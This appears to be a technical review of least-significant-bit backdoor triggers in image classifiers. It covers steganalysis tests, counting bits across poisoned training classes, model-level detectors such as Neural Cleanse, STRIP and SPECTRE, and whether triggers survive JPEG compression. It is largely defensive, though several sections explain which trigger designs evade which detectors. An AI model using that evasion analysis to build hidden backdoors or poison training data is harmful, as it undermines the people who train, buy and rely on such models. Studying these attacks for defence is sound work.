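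Suppose a clean image has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 have equal values and 4,500 belong to each of the groups X and Y. Of the pairs in Y, 1,000 differ only in the last bit. Adding these to the equal pairs gives C = 2,000. If random bits then replace the last bits of 20% of the values, X falls to 4,400 and Y rises to 4,600. The equation becomes 1,000p² − 1,200p + 200 = 0, and the smaller of its two roots, 0.2 and 1, is the correct rate.

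Dumitrescu and colleagues tested 29 photographs with up to 20% of the pixels carrying payload. Their estimates of the payload were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. When they classed images with estimates above 1.8% as suspicious, they wrongly flagged 13.8% of the clean images, missed 11% of those with a 3% payload, and missed none with 5% or more. RS analysis performed almost identically.

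A false alarm rate of 13.8% is too high for routine screening. If one in a thousand submitted images carried a trigger, the test would flag about 138 clean images for every image with a trigger. But an examiner who expects a trigger to fill the least significant bit plane can set the threshold far above 1.8% and avoid most of these false alarms.

The uneven bits of the "Apple" text matter less here than in the chi-square test. If the program writes one colour channel at a time, 55% of horizontally neighbouring payload bits are equal, compared with 50% for random bits. The estimated embedding rate would then be about 68% by calculation, instead of 100%. If the program writes the colours of each pixel in turn, 40% of these bits are equal. The equation then has no exact solution, but a rate of 100% comes closest to solving it, so the results for both write orders point clearly to embedding.

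### Detection rates without false alarms

Joshi and Bhand (2026) report more recent figures for these three tests in *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework*. They embedded encrypted data in 1,000 computer-generated colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, at one and two bits per value.

| Payload, bits per pixel | RS, k = 1 | RS, k = 2 | Sample pairs, k = 1 | Sample pairs, k = 2 | Chi-square, both |
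|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79.7% | 83.0% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 86.3% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 34.5% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 92.2% | 81.2% | 41.5% | 34.8% | 100% |

The perfect chi-square score is almost certainly misleading. At k = 1, a payload of 0.05 bits per pixel occupies at most 1.7% of the colour values. Embedding it would change counts of 90 and 50 to about 89.7 and 50.3, a difference no chi-square test could reliably detect. The test probably flagged the clean images as well.

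The same problem affects the other columns. An eightfold increase in payload raised the RS rate at k = 1 by only 12.5 points, and at k = 2 the rate fell slightly. So most of these detections would probably have happened without any payload. The choice of images may explain this, since a fifth of them were random patterns, whose neighbouring pixels have little in common. Joshi and Bhand warn that their images don't replace tests on real photographs.

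### Why LSB matching needs other tests

LSB matching, which adds or subtracts 1 at random, lacks the fixed pairs of values that the chi-square, RS and sample pairs tests rely on. In *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, Ker calls it much harder to detect than LSB replacement.

Matching still blurs the histogram. If h(n) is the number of pixels with value n in the clean image, and p is the embedding rate, the new count is on average

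(1 − p/2)·h(n) + (p/4)·(h(n − 1) + h(n + 1))

For example, a histogram peak of 90 between two counts of 50 falls to 70 at full embedding, and valleys fill in the same way. One family of tests detects this flattening.

Another test treats the histogram as a wave and splits it into slow and fast variations. Blurring weakens the fast ones, so the balance point, or centre of mass, moves towards the slow end. The examiner doesn't know where this point was in the clean image, so Ker shrinks the suspect image to half its width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels. Averaging removes much of the added noise, so the small version can stand in for the clean image. If the suspect image is clean, its balance point nearly matches that of the small version. Ker also applied the test to a histogram of pairs of neighbouring pixels, which contains more information than a histogram of single values.

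Later methods model the differences between neighbouring pixels and train a classifier to recognise unnatural ones. *LSB Matching Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding* cites an error rate of 16.7% for one such method, at 0.25 bits per pixel. For LSB replacement, Dumitrescu and colleagues missed no images at 0.05 bits per pixel, although they accepted many false alarms.

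The method in the same paper counts small patterns of pixel differences, embeds random data in the suspect image, and counts them again. The counts change more in a clean image than in one that already contains hidden data. A trained classifier uses the size of the change to tell the two apart.

These tests matter less for the LSB backdoors described above, which use replacement.

### Trained detectors

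A defender can train a classifier on clean and altered images instead of designing a test for one embedding method. Ordinary image classifiers do poorly at this task because the picture is much stronger than the hidden signal. Specialised networks such as XuNet and Yedroudj-Net therefore begin with filters that suppress the picture and keep the pixel-level noise. SRNet, a deeper network, learns most of this filtering from examples. An older approach, the rich model, counts tens of thousands of patterns in the filtered noise and passes the counts to a simpler classifier.

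Detection accuracy depends heavily on how much data is hidden. *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography* (2025) tested three detectors on a small and a large payload. The AUC in the table is the chance that the detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUC, small payload | AUC, large payload | Accuracy, large payload |
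|---|---|---|---|
| Rich model with many voting classifiers | 0.544 | 0.886 | 79.27% |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.504 | 0.930 | 82.69% |
| Ye-Net | 0.502 | 0.581 | 55.70% |

All three performed close to chance on the small payload, and Ye-Net did only slightly better on the large one. This experiment used a more sophisticated embedding than plain LSB replacement, which should be easier to detect.

A detector can also fail when the suspect image differs from its training images. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors against twelve hiding methods based on neural networks. Detection was nearly perfect when the test images came from the same source and used the same hiding method as the training images, but much worse with a new collection of images, a new type of payload or an unfamiliar hiding method. Sun and colleagues conclude that the defender's main problem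 is finding representative training data. Checking an image takes only milliseconds, so computing power is not an obstacle.

Some features of an LSB trigger help the defender. The method is simple, so anyone can embed payloads in their own clean images and train a detector on the results. If the suspect images come from a public collection such as CIFAR-10, the defender can train on images from the same collection. The trigger must also be consistent enough for a classifier to learn, and Li and colleagues' backdoored network was in effect a trained detector for the "Apple" text. Detection is harder when the defender doesn't know the payload, because a detector trained on random bits may perform poorly on text or a picture.

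### How image size limits the tests

The same embedding rate is harder to detect in a small image than in a large one. If each payload bit shifts a test result by the same small amount, m bits shift it in proportion to m, while the natural variation from N pixels grows only with √N. Detectability therefore depends on m / √N.

Under the square-root law, the amount of data someone can hide at a constant risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Detection becomes nearly perfect if the payload grows faster than this, and no better than guessing if it grows more slowly. The law applies to imperfect hiding methods, which include every practical method for photographs.

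*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law on single images with three hiding methods and four detectors, and the results agreed with it closely. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the experiment with newer methods for JPEG files and two collections of nearly 10,000 images each. As the images grew, detection became harder if the payload was fixed, became easier if the payload grew in proportion to the number of pixels, and stayed roughly constant if the payload grew with the square root of that number or slightly faster.

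The proof assumes that the parts of an image are independent and alike, which isn't true of photographs. Vlasov also points out that cropping changes an image's content as well as its size, so comparisons between sizes are never perfectly fair. The calculated table below is therefore a rough guide. It starts from a payload of 10,000 bits in a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and shows how much data would be equally detectable in smaller images.

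| Image size | Equally detectable payload | Embedding rate at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000×1,000 | 10,000 bits | 1% |
| 224×224 | 2,240 bits | 4.5% |
| 64×64 | 640 bits | 16% |
| 32×32 | 320 bits | 31% |

A payload in nearly a third of a thumbnail's pixels is about as hard to detect as a payload in 1% of a large photograph's pixels.

Small images weaken the chi-square test most. A CIFAR-10 image has an average of only 24 values for each of the 128 pairs. If the two counts in each pair of a clean image typically differ by 5%, the statistic is, by calculation, only about 0.9 higher than with a random payload. Chance alone makes it vary by about 8, so the test can't distinguish the clean image from one with a payload. In a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the same 5% difference raises the statistic by about 900, which is easy to detect.

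An image's content can matter more than its size, however. Suppose 600 of the 784 pixels in a clean MNIST image are 0 and none are 1. The pair of values 0 and 1 then contributes 300 to the statistic, and a random payload reduces that to about 0.5. The black background makes the payload obvious, even though the image is smaller than a CIFAR-10 thumbnail.

RS and sample pairs analysis do better on thumbnails because they use neighbouring pixels. The smallest images in experiments on these tests had 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so error rates for thumbnails have to be estimated. Scaling the 0.5% spread that Fridrich and colleagues measured gives about 4.6 percentage points for a 32×32 greyscale image. This is probably too low, because shrinking a photograph makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

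The sample pairs equation gives a more cautious estimate. A 32×32 colour image has 2,976 horizontal pairs. If a tenth of them are equal and the others fall into groups X and Y independently, the estimated embedding rate for a clean image has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The estimated rate for the "Apple" text, 68% to 100%, would still be four to six standard deviations above zero.

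The texture block covers only a quarter of the image and would shift the estimate by about 25 points at best, or 1.5 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a 16×16 window exactly over the block would give a result 2.8 standard deviations from zero, but sliding the window across the image means testing 289 positions, and one of them could easily reach that level by chance in a clean image. The examiner would do better to look for pixels with identical low bits in all three channels.

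## What does checking the whole data set, or the trained model, reveal?

A developer who has the whole training set can compare thousands of images and find a trigger that repeats in some of them, even in thumbnails too small to test one by one. By calculation, counting low bits across a class of 5,000 clean images would expose the "Apple" text that Li and colleagues used if as few as 26 poisoned images were added. A customer who receives only the trained model must look for signs of a backdoor in how the model behaves. Researchers have tried few of these checks on LSB triggers, and most of the published trials have flaws that favour the attacker.

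### Counting labels

The simplest check is to count the images under each label, which would show that something was wrong after the attack by Luo and colleagues. With 10% of the whole set poisoned and a single false label, the attack leaves CIFAR-10 with at least 9,500 images under "airplane" and about 4,500 under each of the other labels. It leaves Tiny-ImageNet with about 10,500 images under "Egyptian cat" and about 450 under each of the other labels.

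A smaller attack is harder to notice this way. Li and colleagues needed 200 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which enlarge one class by 4%. That increase would be noticeable in CIFAR-10, where every class has exactly 5,000 training images, but not in a data set whose classes vary in size.

### Counting ones at each position

Because the "Apple" text never varies, all poisoned images have the same lowest bit at any given position. Across clean photographs, that bit should be 0 about as often as 1.

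Suppose an attacker adds 200 poisoned cat images to the 5,000 genuine images labelled "truck". An examiner picks one position, such as the red value of the top left pixel, and counts how many of the 5,200 images have a lowest bit of 1 there. In a clean class, about half would. The genuine trucks contribute about 2,500 ones, and the poisoned images, which all have the same bit at that position, add either 200 or none. The share of ones is therefore about 0.519 or 0.481, a shift of 0.019 from one half. The standard error of the share is √(0.25 / 5,200), or about 0.007, so the shift is about 2.8 standard errors.

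A single position proves little, because about 17 of the 3,072 positions in a clean class would stray that far by chance. In the poisoned class, about half of them do. To combine the positions, the examiner converts each count into standard errors,

z = (number of ones − N/2) / (√N / 2)

where N is the number of images in the class, and then adds up the squares of z over all M positions. A clean class gives a total of about M, with a standard deviation of √(2M). If n of the images carry the trigger, the total exceeds that of a clean class by this many standard deviations:

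√(M/2) × n(n − 1) / N

The term n(n − 1) appears because the test in effect counts pairs of images that agree, and every pair of poisoned images agrees at every position. The table gives calculated results for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean images.

| Poisoned images | Shift at each position, in standard errors | Excess over all positions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
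| 26 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 19 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 76 |
| 200 | 2.77 | 300 |

The examiner doesn't need to know which class to check. If they count all 50,200 images together, 200 poisoned ones still produce an excess of 31 standard deviations.

The same counts reveal the payload. If a position has too many ones, its payload bit is 1, and if it has too few, the bit is 0. Guessing the bits this way with 200 poisoned images is right at about 99.8% of positions, which leaves about seven errors in the lowest plane. The examiner can read "Apple" in the result and then compare every image with the recovered bits. A clean image matches about 1,536 of them, give or take 28, while a poisoned one matches nearly all 3,072. The examiner can then separate out the poisoned images and see that they are cats labelled "truck".

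Counting the lowest bits is much more sensitive than averaging the pixel values, because keeping only the lowest bit removes nearly all of the picture. The trigger moves the average brightness at each position by only about 0.02 steps. That is too small to detect if pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, because the standard error of the average is then about 0.8.

### Where the count could go wrong

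These figures assume that the low bits of clean images are balanced, that images and positions are independent of each other, and that the trigger is always in the same place.

The lowest bits of real photographs are not perfectly balanced between 0 and 1. Pure white, for example, has the value 255, whose lowest bit is 1. If 4% of the clean images in a class are pure white at some position, the share of ones there rises by 0.02, as much as 200 poisoned images would cause. A class of aeroplanes against a bright sky could easily reach that 4%. The examiner can leave out values of 0, 1, 254 and 255, as in the single-image count. Even then, a bias of only 0.25 percentage points at every position would push a clean class five standard deviations above the theoretical total. Comparing classes with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the theory.

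Duplicates also raise the total, because identical pictures have identical low bits. About 320 pairs of exact copies in one class would raise it as much as 26 poisoned images, but exact copies are easy to find and remove before computing the total. Dependence between positions matters less. If the 3,072 positions were equivalent to only 768 independent ones, the excess for 200 poisoned images would fall from 300 standard deviations to 150.

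The count assumes that the trigger stays in one place, but it may still detect the moving block used by Luo and colleagues. A 16×16 block in a 32×32 image covers each central pixel in 89% of possible placements. If three-quarters of the block's lowest bits are ones, and half of the 10,000 images labelled "airplane" carry it, the share of ones at the centre rises by about 0.11, or 22 standard errors. The three-quarters figure is assumed, but it is plausible because flat areas of the trigger picture produce many ones. A block with equal numbers of zeros and ones would leave the count unchanged, but its identical low bits in red, green and blue would still reveal it.

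### Has anyone tried it?

No published experiment seems to have applied a position count to poisoned training data. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that calls the detection of data poisoning a significantly underexplored area of image forensics. The method in *PIFC-CLD* traces a kind of poisoning that uses neither false labels nor a trigger.

Steganalysts have solved a closely related problem. Ker and Lubenko (2009), in *Feature reduction and payload location with WAM steganalysis*, showed how to find where LSB matching has placed its payload, given several images with payload in the same locations. They think a sender could easily avoid this situation but might plausibly reuse a key by mistake. Their method estimates each pixel's value before embedding and calculates the residual, which is the difference between the actual value and the estimate. Residuals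 are slightly larger on average at positions that carry payload. Luo, Li and Yang (2011), in *Locating Steganographic Payload for LSB Matching Embedding*, proposed two residuals that locate the payload more accurately.

*Extracting hidden messages in steganographic images* reports that payload location works against simple LSB steganography but recovers the message bits without their order. This would not hinder someone examining the "Apple" trigger, because Li and colleagues write the text in order from the first value.

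Quach's *Separating Steganographic Images by Embedding Key* addresses a task closer to picking out poisoned images. His algorithm estimates each original image, calculates the residuals and groups images with similar residuals, so that images made with the same key end up together.

In these steganographic cases, the locations repeat but the messages usually differ. A fixed backdoor trigger repeats both the locations and the message, so an examiner can count the raw bits without estimating the original images. However, most images in a poisoned class are clean, whereas every image in Ker and Lubenko's starting set carries payload.

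*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a different defence, which uses a classifier to search the training set for a shared pattern. It estimates the pattern, identifies the target class and removes the suspect images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success to at most 4.9% for a range of faint triggers. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker embedded the pattern, but the method requires far more computation than counting bits.

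### How checks on the trained network work

Spectral methods search for poisoned images in the network's internal signals. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all images with one label, and records each image's signals in one of the last layers as a list of numbers. The defender then subtracts the average list and finds the direction in which the lists vary most. If the trigger produces a strong, distinct signal, the poisoned images lie far out in that direction, and the defender removes the most extreme ones. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced this test for backdoors with as few as 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 5% of one label. SPECTRE, a later refinement, first estimates how clean images vary, using a method that a minority of poisoned images can't distort much.

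STRIP checks each image as it arrives at the trained model by superimposing other pictures on it and recording the model's predictions. For a clean image, the predictions change with the added picture. If the image contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the model still predicts the attacker's label, so unusually uniform predictions suggest a trigger.

TeCo also works on submitted images. It applies several kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at increasing strength and records when the model's answer changes. A clean image usually withstands each kind about equally well, but a triggered image may withstand one kind easily and lose its trigger under slight damage of another kind.

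Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some clean images. Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of every other class. It looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, that minimise

classification loss for the label + λ × (sum of the mask)

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. A backdoor offers a shortcut to the attacker's label, so the mask for that label should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index from how far each mask's size lies from the median, and flags labels whose index exceeds 2. TABOR adds penalties, including one on scattered patterns, to steer the search towards realistic triggers. The penalty on scattered patterns suits a compact patch but not a payload spread over the whole image.

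### The LSB trigger against Neural Cleanse

Li and colleagues conclude that their invisible triggers can evade Neural Cleanse and TABOR, but they report no experiment with TABOR. Their Neural Cleanse results depend more on which classes they attacked than on how they hid the trigger.

Their paper describes two attacks. The first hides text in the least significant bits of images. The second starts with random noise and adjusts it to activate a chosen neuron in a trained network while keeping the noise small. Its three versions limit the total energy of the noise, the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any pixel. The table lists the labels that Neural Cleanse flagged in models trained on GTSRB road signs.

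| Trigger | Any class to label 28 | Class 4 to label 7 | A separate trigger for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible 4×4 square | 2, 12, 28 | Not reported | Not reported |
| LSB text | Not reported | 0, 1, 2 | None |
| Noise, limited energy | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | None |
| Noise, 16 pixels | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | None |
| Noise, limited change per pixel | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | None |

When a trigger worked on images of any class, Neural Cleanse flagged the correct label every time. Li and colleagues report no such result for the LSB text. They argue that Neural Cleanse is designed to find small triggers and can't reconstruct one that covers the whole image. But two of the three noise triggers also spread across the image, and Neural Cleanse detected both. By calculation, a mask with 0.4% opacity at every pixel of a 32×32 image can shift mid-range values by half an intensity level, about the average effect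 of one payload bit. The mask's opacity values add up to about 4, the same as for a solid 2×2 square, so the penalty on the mask would not rule it out.

Neural Cleanse did not correctly identify the LSB text when it linked only one source class to one target, because the method looks for a change that works on all other classes and that model has no such shortcut. It did flag three labels, so a cautious customer might still have rejected the model. But the flags may be false alarms, since labels 2 and 12 appeared alongside the correct one in the test with the visible square. Li and colleagues list no result for a clean network, which would show how often false alarms occur.

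*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) offers an explanation for such errors. Some classes have such strong or distinctive features that they look suspicious even in a model without a backdoor. At low poisoning rates, the trigger's signal may also be too weak to stand out. The paper's remedy relies on a difference in how classes get their scores. A target class's score comes from the trigger and the class's natural features, while other classes' scores come from natural features alone.

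In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang and colleagues (2019) search for the smallest change that moves most images from one given class to another, and repeat this for every ordered pair of classes. The method is designed for imperceptible triggers and also estimates the trigger pattern. It takes longer than Neural Cleanse because 43 road-sign classes require 1,806 searches instead of 43. The method should cover an LSB trigger that links two classes, but Li and colleagues, who cite the work, did not test the method.

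Giving every label its own trigger also defeats the comparison, because no label is unusual when all 43 have a shortcut. The highest anomaly index for the LSB text was only 1.37. But this attack leaves far more evidence in the training data. The average GTSRB class has about 910 images, so a 5% poisoning rate means about 46 poisoned images per class. If the images measure 32×32, the position count in a typical class would be about 85 standard deviations above the expected value.

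Li and colleagues also argue, again without testing it, that STRIP would fail because superimposing another picture breaks a faint trigger. In the simple filter model used above to estimate learnability, adding a second picture that varies as much as the first weakens the trigger relative to the picture by a factor of only about 1.4. That might be enough to hide a marginal trigger, but a strongly learned one could survive.

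### Two defences that failed on every kind of trigger

Luo and colleagues tested their four-bit texture block against SPECTRE and D-BR and concluded that the attack is robust against both. D-BR is a defence that tries to separate poisoned images from clean ones, then retrains the network to remove the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 results for all five attacks they compared suggest a different interpretation.

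| Attack | Poisoned images flagged by SPECTRE | Clean images flagged by SPECTRE | Attack success after D-BR | Clean accuracy after D-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9.7% | 15.6% | 9.42% | 36.84% |
| WaNet | 14.2% | 15.3% | 89.53% | 66.42% |
| ReFool | 8.8% | 15.7% | 0% | 9.98% |
| Low Frequency | 7.3% | 15.9% | 76.28% | 12.33% |
| LSB texture block | 6.0% | 16.0% | 85.94% | 11.75% |

SPECTRE flagged exactly 7,500 of the 50,000 images in every case. Picking 7,500 images at random would catch 15% of the poisoned ones, and SPECTRE caught a smaller share than that for all five attacks. It missed most images with a BadNets patch, a visible trigger that such methods should find easily. The detector seems to have been set up incorrectly, so we can learn almost nothing about LSB triggers from these results.

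Spectral methods probably failed because so many images were poisoned. They rely on poisoned images being a minority that lies far from the average. Here, poisoned images made up at least half of those labelled "airplane", so the average lay at least as close to them as to the genuine airplanes, and the genuine ones could look like the outliers. On Tiny-ImageNet, about 95% of the images labelled "Egyptian cat" were poisoned. SPECTRE flagged 10.6% of the poisoned images there and 15.5% of the clean ones, with identical counts for the LSB block and the Low Frequency attack. Luo and colleagues also cite the 2018 *Spectral Signatures* paper as their source for SPECTRE, so it is unclear which of the two methods they ran.

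D-BR destroyed the classifier attacked with the LSB block. The network's accuracy was 11.75%, and random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A network that assigned every image to the attacker's target class would also have an accuracy of 10%, and its attack success rate would be 100% without any trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, attack success was 98.74%, but accuracy fell to 0.70%, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes, so that network was unusable too. Of the five CIFAR-10 results, only the one for WaNet combines high attack success with a network that still partly works.

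The same problem undermines a comparison between versions of the LSB attack. After D-BR, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 7.18% for a texture block in a fixed place, 6.96% for a moving block without the texture code, and 85.94% for the moving texture block. Luo and colleagues infer that texture and movement together protect the trigger, but they don't give the clean accuracy after D-BR for the first two versions. If all three networks collapsed, the figures may only reflect which label each one ended up predicting.

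Luo and colleagues acknowledge near the end of their paper that STRIP, TeCo and SCAn (which tests whether the images under one label form two groups inside the network) all identified the backdoor. They give no figures, but they attribute the detections to the trigger's repeated content, which makes triggered images produce similar outputs and cluster together inside the network. The STRIP result is also evidence against the argument that mixing in another picture destroys an LSB trigger, at least when k = 4.

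### Small changes to the image, large traces in the model

Tajalli and colleagues provide better evidence of what faint triggers do to a network, although none of the ten attacks they measured used LSB embedding. The table gives the average rank of four attacks by the size of their footprint in the image, in the network's internal features and in its weights. Ranks run from 0 for the smallest footprint in the comparison to 1 for the largest.

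| Attack | Image | Features | Weights and channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (coarser colour steps) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets (visible patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond (designed to leave few traces in the weights) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

In both the weights and the features, BppAttack, the attack most similar to an LSB trigger, was about as conspicuous as the visible patch. None of the ten attacks was the least conspicuous in all three places.

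One of the measures needs only the model's weights, which would make it convenient for a customer to run. It estimates how strongly each internal channel could amplify a change in its input and reports the highest value. With 5% of the training set poisoned, BppAttack raised this value to between 1.5 and 1.9 times that of a clean network on all four data sets, so a high value is grounds for suspicion. However, the measure varied by about 17% between training runs, and networks with a BadNets patch scored close to clean ones. A normal value therefore doesn't show that a network is clean.

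The trace also depends on whether the network learns the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, BppAttack failed on Tiny-ImageNet and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with success rates of 4.7% and 1.0%. When the attack failed, the value was slightly below that of a clean network. An LSB trigger with one or two bits could look equally harmless in a model that never learned it, so a small trace is hard to interpret without the attack success rate.

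Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on two of the data sets. Each tended to do best against attacks that caused large changes in what it examined, whether images, features or weights, and none tracked changes in all three. An attack that gets past Neural Cleanse may therefore be easy to detect with a method that examines features or weights.

### A different trigger for every image

Most of these checks rely on some form of repetition. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021), Yuezun Li, Yiming Li and colleagues try to remove that repetition with an attack called ISSBA. It uses an encoder network to hide a short string, such as the name of the target label, in each image. They train the encoder together with a decoder that learns to read the string back. The encoder adds faint noise that depends on the image, so the same string produces a different pattern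 in each one.

With 10% of each training set poisoned, ISSBA succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on 200 classes of ImageNet and on photographs of 100 celebrities. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Neural Cleanse reconstructed only meaningless patterns, and under STRIP the model's predictions varied more than they did with fixed triggers. Removing 20% of the neurons in one layer cut the success rate of a faint fixed pattern to below 10%, but ISSBA's stayed above 95%.

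A position count would probably miss this trigger too, because the low bits at a given position no longer agree across images. Counting the images under each label would catch the attack, since the target label in the ImageNet test has about 10,500 images and the others have about 450 each. That imbalance also weakens the paper's result for Spectral Signatures, which gave clean images unexpectedly high scores. About 95% of the images under the target label are poisoned, so the clean ones are the outliers.

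The triggers may also have more in common than their appearance suggests. Yuezun Li and colleagues took the noise made for one test image and added it to another. On ImageNet, attack success fell to 23.3%, so the network had mostly learned to respond to noise made for the image it was added to. On the celebrity faces, attack success stayed at 98.1%, so those noise patterns evidently share a feature that the network detects, and a defender might be able to find it too.

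ISSBA's variety comes with larger changes to the pixels. Its images have a PSNR of about 27 dB on ImageNet, and the largest change to a pixel value in each image averages 83. Random four-bit LSB replacement has a calculated PSNR of 32 dB and changes a value by at most 15.

Carrying a new random payload in each image would hide an LSB trigger from the position count, but it would also leave the network with no fixed pattern to learn, as with the parity trigger of Ma and colleagues. ISSBA avoids this problem because its encoder, unlike plain bit replacement, produces noise with features that a classifier can recognise across images.

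## Does the trigger survive ordinary image processing?

An LSB trigger survives exact copying and the conversion to decimals before training. Triggers that use one or two bits per value rarely survive JPEG compression, and resizing weakens them. Four-bit triggers are more likely to survive because they change the pixel values more, but this also makes them easier to see. A defender can clear the lowest bits of every image, which removes the trigger completely if it lies within those bits. Clearing four bits lowers accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points.

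A trigger has to survive any processing applied before training, so that the network can learn it, and any processing applied at test time, so that the learned pattern still reaches the network.

| Step | Before or during training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | When someone saves or shares the data set | When someone uploads or sends the image |
| Resizing | To fit the network's input size | To fit the network's input size |
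| Random cropping and flipping | Often, to add variety | Rarely |
| Added noise | Sometimes, to add variety | From cameras and scanners, or as a defence |
| Conversion to decimals | Nearly always | Nearly always |

Converting pixel values to floating point preserves the trigger. Software divides each value by 255, so 138 becomes 0.5412 and 139 becomes 0.5451. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, enough to keep all 256 values distinct. Ma and colleagues relied on this for their parity trigger, which changes pixel values by a single step that a program can still read after the division.

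### What JPEG does to the low bits

JPEG first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to describe each block with 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. JPEG then rounds every coefficient to the nearest multiple of a step size, which causes most of the loss.

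At quality 75, a common default, the usual table for the brightness channel has steps from 5 to 61, and half are 29 or more. The largest steps apply to the finest patterns, which people see least well.

The transform preserves the total squared size of a change. Random one-bit embedding changes pixel values by about 0.7 (root mean square), so it adds noise of about 0.7 to each coefficient. Four-bit embedding adds about 6.5. In a smooth block, most coefficients are close to zero, and noise survives rounding only if it exceeds half a step. The table gives the calculated chance that it survives, assuming normally distributed noise, a clean coefficient of exactly zero and the same payload in all three colour channels.

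| k | Noise per coefficient | Survives a step of 5 | Survives a step of 20 | Survives a step of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.04% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 2 | 1.6 | 11% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 3 | 3.2 | 44% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 4 | 6.5 | 70% | 13% | 0.01% |

At quality 95 the smallest steps shrink to 1, and one-bit noise would survive those about half the time.

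The trigger survives better in textured blocks, because their coefficients can lie anywhere between two multiples of the step. With a step of 5, a shift of 0.5 pushes about one coefficient in ten to the next multiple, so the shift survives on average. But rounding also adds an error to each coefficient of about 1.4 at a step of 5 and 5.8 at a step of 20, both large compared with a one-bit trigger.

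Whether a trigger survives also depends on its payload. The "Apple" text used by Li and colleagues forms vertical stripes that recur every eight pixels, the width of a JPEG block, so its signal is concentrated in a few coefficients. If the text fills the lowest plane one colour channel at a time, the most affected coefficient changes by about 1.5, by calculation. The step for that coefficient is 8, so the text should still mostly disappear. A flat area of the four-bit texture block used by Luo and colleagues would survive easily if it filled a JPEG block. Its payload of 15 brightens pixels by 7.5 on average, which raises the coefficient for average brightness by 60, against a step of 8. However, the brighter patch is also easier to notice.

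### Measured survival

The most detailed measurements come from research on passport photographs, where a fragile hidden mark is useful because damage to it reveals tampering. In *LSB-based Fragile Watermarking for Image Integrity Verification Under Morphing Attacks*, Ghiani, Soggiu and colleagues (2026) hid a logo in 827 face photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They embedded one, three or five bits per value and scattered the logo's pixels across the image.

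| Bits per value | PSNR of the photograph | SSIM of the photograph | SSIM of the recovered logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.46 dB | 0.9977 | 0.5794 |
| 3 | 37.76 dB | 0.9447 | 0.9280 |
| 5 | 25.24 dB | 0.5752 | 0.9800 |

These scores are for unaltered images. Ghiani and colleagues then altered the three-bit photographs and tried to recover the logo. JPEG and WebP compression at qualities from 80 to 100, blur, and random noise were among the most destructive changes. Shrinking the photograph and restoring its size also caused clear damage. Sharpening and salt-and-pepper noise did the least damage. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white but leaves the other pixels, and the payload in them, unchanged.

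Recovering a logo is a stricter test than activating a backdoor, because a classifier only needs enough of the pattern to tell triggered images from clean ones. The damage also varied systematically with the kind of processing. A network given only the damaged three-bit logos identified which of six kinds of processing had been used with 97.6% accuracy.

*Poison Ink* (2021) proposes a rival attack and compares it with the LSB trigger of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It describes the LSB trigger as very fragile when common transformations alter the image at test time, and suggests that a CIFAR-10 classifier may ignore the pattern as random noise.

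Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested other faint triggers with both the training and test images compressed. With JPEG 2000, BppAttack succeeded 48.27% of the time on CIFAR-10. Wang, Zhai and Ma had reported 99.91% without compression, although they also controlled the training. Clean accuracy was 88.09% for the network with BppAttack and 92.85% for one without poison, as one would expect if many poisoned images had lost their trigger but kept their wrong label. WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding fine grain, still succeeded 75.09% of the time.

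Coarser trigger patterns survive image processing better. In *Checkerboard* (2026), JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the success rate of a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard trigger below 1% on CIFAR-10, but a version with larger squares remained effective under milder compression.

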